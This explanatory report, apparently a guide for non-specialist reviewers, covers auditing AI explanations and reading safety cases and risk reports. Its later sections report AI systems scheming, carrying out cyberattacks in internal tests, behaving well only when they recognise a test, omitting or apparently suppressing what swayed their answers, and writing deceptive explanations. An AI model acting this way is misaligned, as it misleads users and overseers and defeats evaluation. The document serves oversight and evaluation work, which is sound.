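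Burger also found that an explanation can fit worst near the case it is meant to explain. In a simulation with two features, he explained a neural network's output at 50 points where the network gave two answers almost equal probability. The average squared difference between the explanation's probabilities and the network's was 0.054 over the whole surrounding area, but 0.109 close to the point being explained. The explanation's skill was 0.74 over the whole area and 0.26 close to the point. Real systems have more features and may behave differently, but clients near the cut-off often most need an accurate explanation.

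Averages can also hide differences between groups of people. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured fidelity on real data about incomes, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. Overall fidelity was above 85% for every model explained with LIME or Shapley values. But when LIME was used to explain a neural network that predicted who would pass the bar exam, fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21 points below the average. In the intensive care data, the equivalent gap between the sexes was less than one point.

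The group with the lowest fidelity was not always a minority, so a reviewer should ask for the fidelity of explanations for every group. Training the explanations to work better for groups with low fidelity narrowed some of the gaps but didn't close them all. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, describes a study of healthcare predictions in which fidelity was significantly lower for minority patients. The study attributed this to the small number of such patients in the training data.

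### Why outsiders can't easily check explanations

Clients who distrust the scorer might pool the explanations they received and look for contradictions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many cases such an audit needs. Their auditor sees a random sample of cases, each with the model's output and an explanation of that output. The auditor cannot look inside the model or choose the cases.

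Each explanation consists of a region and a simple rule that should hold there. For example, the region might be clients aged 50 to 55 who have been out of work for 12 to 18 months, and the rule might be that they score below 50. An explanation counts as bad if its rule gives the wrong output for at least a set fraction γ of the cases in its region. The auditor has to estimate what share of the explanations are bad.

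To test an explanation, the auditor needs other clients who fall inside its region. If the region covers 1% of clients, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten who fall inside it. If it covers one client in a million, the auditor would need a sample of about ten million to find ten. Regions shrink quickly as explanations include more facts: if each of 20 unrelated facts rules out half of all clients, only about one client in a million is left.

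An auditor might hope to get around this by combining weak evidence from many explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this can fail. Let λ be the share of cases in the smallest region, and ε the larger of the two margins of error that the auditor will accept. For any method of auditing, there is a model and a set of explanations for which the auditor's estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time if the sample is no larger than

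c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε)),

where c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. When ε is small, this is roughly proportional to 1/λ, so halving the smallest region doubles the number of cases the auditor needs. The proof constructs models for which a handful of cases in a region provides no information at all about whether the explanation is bad.

A second theorem gives a sample size that is always enough. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it is

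1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²),

where ε₁ is the margin of error on γ and ε₂ the margin on the share of bad explanations. This also grows in proportion to 1/λ, so the size of the regions really is the main obstacle.

The lower limit describes the worst case, so an auditor may do better with a particular model. Explanations of data with few features can cover large regions. But in a simple artificial example from Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, linear explanations are either wrong for at least a sixth of their region or cover no more than 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With ten features, that is at most one case in 19,683. The theorems don't apply to Shapley values, which have no clear region.

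Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can't guarantee that explanations of complex models are true, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. An auditor who can run the scorer on any file could create a hundred plausible clients inside one region instead of waiting for them to turn up in a sample.

### When one counterfactual is enough

If the auditor can choose the cases and trust the answers, explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries an audit needs. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) study how many queries an auditor needs to find out whether a model is sensitive to one feature, such as a home postcode. The auditor knows the type of model and receives an output and an explanation for each query.

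A single query is enough to show whether a linear classifier uses a feature, if the explanation is the closest counterfactual. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off. The closest counterfactual is the smallest change to a client's features that reaches the cut-off, and it changes each feature in proportion to its weight. Suppose the weights are 2 for qualifications, 1 for recent work and 0 for the branch code. The closest counterfactual changes qualifications twice as much as recent work and does not change the branch code. If the branch code does change, the classifier uses it.

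This depends on measuring closeness as the straight-line distance across all features. A more practical counterfactual, such as getting a forklift licence, changes only one feature, so the auditor learns nothing from it about the others.

Other explanations save the auditor fewer queries. Yadav and colleagues also tested anchors, which are regions where the model's answer stays the same. In the worst case, anchors don't help an auditor of a linear classifier, but typical anchors on income data cut the number of queries by more than half.

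For a decision tree, the explanation is the series of questions that led to the answer. In the worst case, the number of queries an auditor needs grows in line with the size of the tree, but the average is much lower. In a credit-default tree with 1,030 nodes, the auditor took 54 queries on average to discover that the tree used the applicant's sex, compared with 905 for random tests without explanations. *XAudit* doesn't prove a similar reduction in queries for neural networks.

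Random tests work on any model. The tester takes random pairs of cases that differ only in the feature of interest and checks whether the output changes. If the feature changes the output in 5% of pairs, testing 59 pairs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If it changes the output in only 1%, the tester needs 299 pairs for the same chance.

Yadav and colleagues assume that the seller answers truthfully. An auditor can't detect a seller who answers every query with a substitute model, so the researchers suggest giving the real one to a trusted third party. If the outputs are genuine but the explanations may be false, checking anchors can take more queries than the random tests, and they recommend doing without the explanations. The head of the employment office should probably also do without explanations from a seller they have no particular reason to trust.

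### True explanations that the seller has selected

Many changes could raise the same client's score, so a seller can choose which true counterfactual to show. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) found that an auditor can rarely detect this selection afterwards, even when the seller discloses its code and procedure.

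In one simulated audit, the explanations for the first ten cases were all consistent with the provider's stated selection rule, but those for eight of the first 100 were not. Ordinary variation between runs of the same explanation tool could also be larger than the effect of selection. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend standard, reproducible procedures over trying to catch selection later. An office could apply this by agreeing with the seller on the tool, its settings and the selection rule before anyone generates an explanation.

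In a user study, Lakkaraju and Bastani found that selectively chosen explanations could make law students familiar with bail decisions far more willing to trust a biased model.

*ExpProof* (2025) presents a cryptographic method for a company to prove that it computed an explanation correctly from its model without revealing the model. The proof can't rule out that somebody trained the model to produce harmless-looking explanations, so a reviewer would still need to test how the model behaves.

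### When developers mark their own work

Many bad explanations are probably honest mistakes. For *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025), Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues asked 194 graduate students to write two explanations of an AI tool that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. One explanation covered the tool in general and the other covered individual results. The students were taking a course on software engineering and machine learning, and 63% of the class had some experience as data scientists. Each spent about eight hours on the task.

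The first experiment randomly assigned 124 participants to one of six versions of a policy on explanations. The policy was either one sentence or the same sentence followed by a detailed list of requirements. Its stated purpose was either to help people work effectively with AI or to preserve people's dignity, and some versions stated no purpose. Participants also had to assess whether they had complied and provide evidence.

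Neither the policy's level of detail nor the purpose made much difference to compliance or to the quality of the explanations. Many participants said they had complied when they clearly had not. The experiment could have missed a moderate effect, because comparing the 67 people given the short policy with the 57 given the detailed one would reliably detect only differences of at least about 25 percentage points.

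In the next semester, 70 students received the detailed policy and knew their grade depended on following it. Compliance improved on most points, but only 20% properly reported which personal data the tool used, and 47% told users how to report misuse or harm. The researchers judged that 86% of the explanations of individual results still required knowledge of machine learning, compared with 88% in the first experiment. The comparison between semesters is weaker than the one between policies because students weren't randomly assigned to stricter enforcement and the second group was also told who their readers would be.

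The researchers judged about 7% of the explanations of individual results and 12% of the general ones to be wrong or unreadable even to experts. For example, one participant printed the importance scores for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers.

Nahar and colleagues assessed the explanations themselves and didn't test them on nurses or patients. The students also lacked the medical colleagues and compliance staff that a manufacturer might have. Still, the results give good reason not to accept a developer's statement that its explanations meet a policy, especially since most developers of high-risk systems in the EU will assess their own compliance.

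### Checks a reviewer can commission

A non-specialist doesn't need to run these tests personally, but does need to decide what to ask for. The most useful check is an independent test of the system on past clients whose outcomes the office already knows, with results reported separately for each group. This would show that the scorer is 40% accurate for returning carers, even if every explanation were false.

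A model's owner can do much of the evaluation under an auditor's supervision. In a protocol from *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026), the owner evaluates enough cases to support a claim about the model's average performance, and the auditor checks a much smaller number. If g is the smallest discrepancy the auditor wants to catch, the owner's work grows with 1/g² and the auditor's with 1/g. To catch a discrepancy of one percentage point, the owner needs roughly 10,000 evaluations and the auditor 100, ignoring constant factors. No published experiment appears to have tested whether people make better deployment decisions when they receive independent results.

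A reviewer can also choose the cases. To test the district explanation, the reviewer would choose group members who live outside the district and people outside the group who live in it. To test the branch code explanation, the reviewer would choose pairs of files that differ only in the code. Invented cases should describe people who could exist, because a model's answers about impossible people reveal little about how it treats real ones. When Burger generated cases by adding random noise to real census records, about 73% broke a basic physical limit, for example by having a negative capital gain.

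Some evidence from studies with people suggests that choosing cases helps. The crowd workers who could adjust applicants' details understood an admissions algorithm better than those who saw fixed profiles. In a small follow-up by Lakkaraju and Bastani, six participants could explore the biased model by asking, for instance, how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it. Six people are too few to show how well this works, and nobody tested whether they would also have rejected a sound model. One of the dog-breed experiments was a larger test of telling reviewers what fault to look for, but this may only have made them stricter.

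Finally, the office can set its acceptance criteria before it sees any results. It might require the scorer to be right about at least 60 of 100 randomly chosen returning carers. A scorer that is right 40% of the time would pass this test less than once in 10,000 attempts, while one that is right 70% of the time would fail it only about 1% of the time. The office could also require an explanation to predict the scorer's output in 18 of 20 cases that the reviewer has chosen because a rival explanation predicts a different output, and the district explanation would be wrong in all 20.

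Setting criteria early also stops the seller from choosing a flattering measure after seeing the results. The closest test on people, the third apartment experiment, gives some support for committing to a view first. Nobody appears to have tested whether reviewers who set criteria in advance reject more defective systems, or whether they stick to those criteria when a system they want to buy fails.

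## What reviewers can learn from safety reports and a language model's own explanations

The head of the employment office might next consider a general-purpose language model, for example to summarise clients' files and draft letters to them. Feature attributions are of little use here because staff can ask such a model to do almost anything, including tasks its developer never tested. Developers therefore mostly describe the model as a whole, in long documents.

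A system card describes a model and reports its results on tests of ability and safety. In a risk report, the developer makes a case for how likely its models are to cause serious harm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the August 2026 edition is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). One part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. That part contains eight numbered claims, a list of limitations, and Claude's review of the assessment, which the office shouldn't count as an independent opinion.

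Some developers also publish safety cases. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reviewer can read this as an explanation of that one answer.

Risk reports are mostly about catastrophes, so if the office wants to know whether the model misstates the rules on benefits, it will have to test that itself. A non-specialist can still learn something by comparing editions. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues) put the risk from misaligned models at "very low, but not fully negligible". SiliconANGLE reports that by August 2026 Anthropic had moved from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to recent incidents, after three of its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. A reviewer can ask what probability each rating stands for without understanding the tests.

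### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case consists of a claim about what will not go wrong, evidence such as test results, and an argument connecting the evidence to the claim. In an invented example, a seller offers an office an AI assistant for drafting letters.

| Part | Example | What the head of the office can judge | What needs a specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant will not put one client's details into another client's letter. | Whether this is the harm that matters most, and whether the claim covers how staff will use the assistant | Very little, if the seller defines its terms |
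| Argument | The assistant can reveal only what it can see, and the software shows it one file at a time. | Whether caseworkers ever paste in text from a second file | Whether the software really keeps the files apart |
| Evidence | None of 2,000 test letters contained another client's details. | Whether the test letters resemble the office's own, and whether 2,000 is enough | Whether the test could have missed a leak, or the model behaved differently because it recognised the test |

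Whether 2,000 test letters are enough depends on how many letters the office sends. If the assistant leaked details in 0.15% of letters, a test of 2,000 would still find no leaks about 5% of the time. So an office that sends 50,000 letters a year can't confidently rule out 75 leaks a year. The caseworkers may also know something the seller doesn't, such as how often they copy text from one file to another. If they do this often, the argument fails no matter how many test letters had no leaks.

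Google DeepMind's safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model has the same three parts. The claim is that the model can't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The argument is that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and enough situational awareness, or knowledge of its own circumstances, to do so, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. The evidence comes from tests on tasks that stand in for real ones.

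*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports what six outside reviewers found after spending about a day a week on the case for three months. They praised the case as unusually explicit but also raised objections, several of which need no knowledge of machine learning. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". The case covered "internal deployment" without making clear whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case when it decided to deploy the model.

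The reviewers also checked whether the developer had provided the evidence it cited. The developer described its support for one premise, that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, as "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found neither, only a short paragraph with an analogy to human employees. The argument depends on that premise. If ordinary oversight can miss something disastrous, a model may not need great stealth to cause severe harm, so a test showing that it lacks stealth is much less reassuring.

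The reviewers offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it deployed faulty code that sent over four million orders in 45 minutes. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both incidents were accidents, so they don't show that a deliberate saboteur would succeed. But the CrowdStrike case alone shows that one bad change can pass ordinary controls and do enormous damage.

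The evidence was harder to judge, even for this team. Two members tried to calculate how strongly the test results supported the claims. They found the exercise valuable but could not use its results directly. The developer had also set no clear expiry date for the case. The developer is working to improve some of the abilities that the case says the model lacks, because they make the product more useful, so a case that holds for one version could fail for the next. A buyer should therefore check which version the seller tested.

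### What METR could read and the public could not

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. Its staff are specialists, so their judgements are evidence about the reports but not about how lay readers would respond to them.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

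Their reason for agreeing matters as much as the agreement, because good safeguards might still work on a more capable model, while limited capability stops being a protection as soon as the next model is better. Anthropic already had an unreleased model, Model 2, that it considered a "noticeable improvement" on its predecessor for many internal tasks.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked from the internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring of the models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of the public could therefore have reached the same verdict as METR while trusting the monitoring too much. As an invented example, suppose a model has a 10% chance of attempting something harmful in a given year. The remaining risk is 1% if monitoring stops 90% of attempts, but 5% if it stops only half.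 Some readers would call both risks low but might approve fewer uses at 5%.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they used no evidence beyond the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

A similar gap appeared in the part of the report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. The public version put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of two, the level Anthropic uses as an early warning. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. "Not yet two" is technically correct for 1.97, but a reader could easily take it to mean 1.3.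 METR's reviewers agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but they thought the models had plausibly crossed the warning threshold.

Developers can have good reasons for withholding evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

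In both examples, the private material was less reassuring than the public version. Two examples from one company don't establish a rule, but they give public readers a reason to be less confident than the text alone would justify. Readers can also look for an outside reviewer's statement on redactions and check whether the conclusions depended on the hidden parts. If they did, readers have to trust the reviewer's judgement without being able to verify it.

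Readers who know only that an outside reviewer agreed with a developer can also miss weaknesses in the developer's argument. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic surveyed staff about how they used its models, and concluded that the risk from AI automating research was very low. METR (2026) objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Anyone could notice the small sample, but finding the miscount required access to the individual answers.

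Specialists usually have much more evidence than the document under review. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, using the system card, outside research, its own measurements of the model and non-public material from Anthropic. Its main disagreement with the report concerned evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would get excellent results in a system card, and even a careful reader of the card would not see the problem.

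### How often written reasoning mentions what changed the answer

Suppose a caseworker asks a language model to assess a client's job prospects and adds a note saying that the client will probably never work again. The model gives a gloomy assessment, and its written reasoning discusses only qualifications and the local job market. Running the file again without the note would show whether the note had influenced the assessment and the reasoning had left that out.

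Researchers use the same method with exam questions. They ask a model each question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer, select the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer, and count how often its reasoning acknowledges the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The hints influenced 10,276 of the answers given with a hint, or about 29%. The share of these influenced answers in which the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this share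 better than its size did.

Acknowledgement also varied with the kind of hint. Across all the models, it was lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and for sycophancy hints (53.9%), which test whether a model goes along with an answer someone suggests. The caseworker's note is closest to a sycophancy hint.

A reviewer who sees only final answers would miss most acknowledgements of the hint. In Young's keyword search, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in what they tell the user. Answers may also omit the hint simply because they are shorter than the reasoning and leave most of it out. Either way, an office that wants to use written reasoning as evidence should ask the seller for the full reasoning.

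These percentages depend heavily on who or what does the counting. In related work, Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For sycophancy hints, agreement between two of the methods was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The 53.9% is therefore a rough figure, and a seller could make its model look better by choosing a generous method.

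A high acknowledgment rate also doesn't make a model safe, because it doesn't measure how often hints sway the model. A model that is swayed in 5% of cases and acknowledges the hint in 40% of those fails to acknowledge the influence in 3% of all cases. For a model that is swayed in 40% of cases and acknowledges the hint in 90% of those, the figure is 4%. A reviewer should ask how often hints sway the model as well as how often it acknowledges them.

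Chen and colleagues found that unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a long explanation is not necessarily a faithful one. Faithfulness may also depend on whether a hint is helpful or harmful. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Anyone who tested that model only with harmful hints would have greatly overestimated how much its reasoning disclosed.

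Reasoning can still help a reviewer find faults. Baker and colleagues, whom Young also cites, argue that it can be informative for monitoring even when it doesn't fully match what happened inside the model. If the office reads in the reasoning about a returning carer that a career break shows a lack of commitment, it has found a problem worth investigating. It learns much less when career breaks don't appear in the reasoning, because the model may have used them anyway.

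None of the leading closed models of late 2026 are among the 12 models, so a buyer can't apply these rates to them. Newer models may not be easier to check. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, report concerns that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor for misaligned behaviour.

### Convincing reasons for false claims

Language models can also write persuasive explanations for false claims. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such explanations on 589 people. Each participant rated 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia, from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). After each rating, an AI labeled the statement true or false, and the participant could revise the rating. Some participants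 saw only the label, and others also saw an explanation. For every participant, the AI was honest about some statements and deceptive about others.

Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. They also increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more than wrong labels alone did. People's prior beliefs could account for part of the difference between honest and deceptive explanations, because someone who already believes a true headline can't become much more confident when an honest AI confirms it. But prior beliefs can't explain why wrong labels had a larger effect when they came with reasons, so the reasons themselves seem to have persuaded people.

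Some of the explanations were logically invalid, meaning that their reasons wouldn't support the conclusion even if true. Participants found these explanations less credible, and the explanations were less effective at deceiving them. People who thought more reflectively or had less trust in AI were not necessarily harder to deceive.

Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments. That might help, but their experiment varied the explanations and did not train anyone, so it can't show how well such training would work. The training would also miss many deceptions, because a valid argument can start from a false premise. For example, "The assistant never sees two files at once, so it can't mix them up" is a valid argument. If the assistant does sometimes see two files at once, the conclusion is unreliable, and only someone who checks the software will find out.

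This limits what non-specialists can learn from reading a safety case closely. They can often tell whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and should reject the argument if it doesn't. If it does, they still need some independent reason to believe the premises. Participants in this experiment judged headlines and trivia, usually with some knowledge of their own. A procurement officer reading about a model's internal safeguards may have no such knowledge, which could make a fluent but false explanation even more persuasive.

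### Studies of people who read safety documents

No published experiment appears to have asked policymakers, assessors or lay readers to use a safety case, system card or risk report to decide whether a current language model should be deployed. We therefore don't know how often they would approve a defective model, or whether a longer document would help them.

In the closest experiments, people judged single answers or cases, not whether a model was fit for use. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), 192 online participants used a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 to help them answer four two-option questions. The researchers varied whether participants saw arguments and advised everyone on how to cross-examine the model, for example by asking about each option separately in a fresh conversation. In the debate experiment by Liu and colleagues, judges decided which of two AI debaters was accusing the real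 culprit in a detective story.

Other industries have used safety cases for much longer, and engineers there usually worry about confirmation bias in how people read them, the tendency to interpret information as support for what one already believes. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which proposes a stricter method for writing safety cases, calls this a natural concern, since the people who write a case are trying to support the system. Competent outside reviewers are a good defence, but they typically review a case only occasionally and mostly near the end, when a developer has the most to lose from a rejection.

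One remedy is to look for evidence that the system is unsafe. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) recommends building the safety argument on earlier analyses in which engineers set out to show that hazards exist. Someone looking for ways that letters could go wrong is more likely than someone trying to prove the assistant safe to think of the caseworker who pastes in a second file.

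Research on the readers relies largely on what practitioners say. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) interviewed and then surveyed nine people from fields such as aviation, railways and medical devices, including two assessors from a US federal certifying agency, about benefits, difficulties and good practice. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports that some practitioners use formal assessments of confidence to help counter confirmation bias, and that a poor safety culture can be an obstacle. Both studies can show what experienced people find useful, but neither tested whether they would catch the flaws in a defective case.

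*Assurance 2.0* also recommends writing a countercase, a safety case for the opposite conclusion. The team that reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case wrote several. The head of the employment office could do this on a small scale by asking a colleague to spend an afternoon arguing that the assistant will leak clients' details, then asking the seller to reply. This could make reviewers too strict. *Assurance 2.0* says that too much caution can lead people to reject good systems, and the warning in one of the dog-breed experiments may have had that effect.
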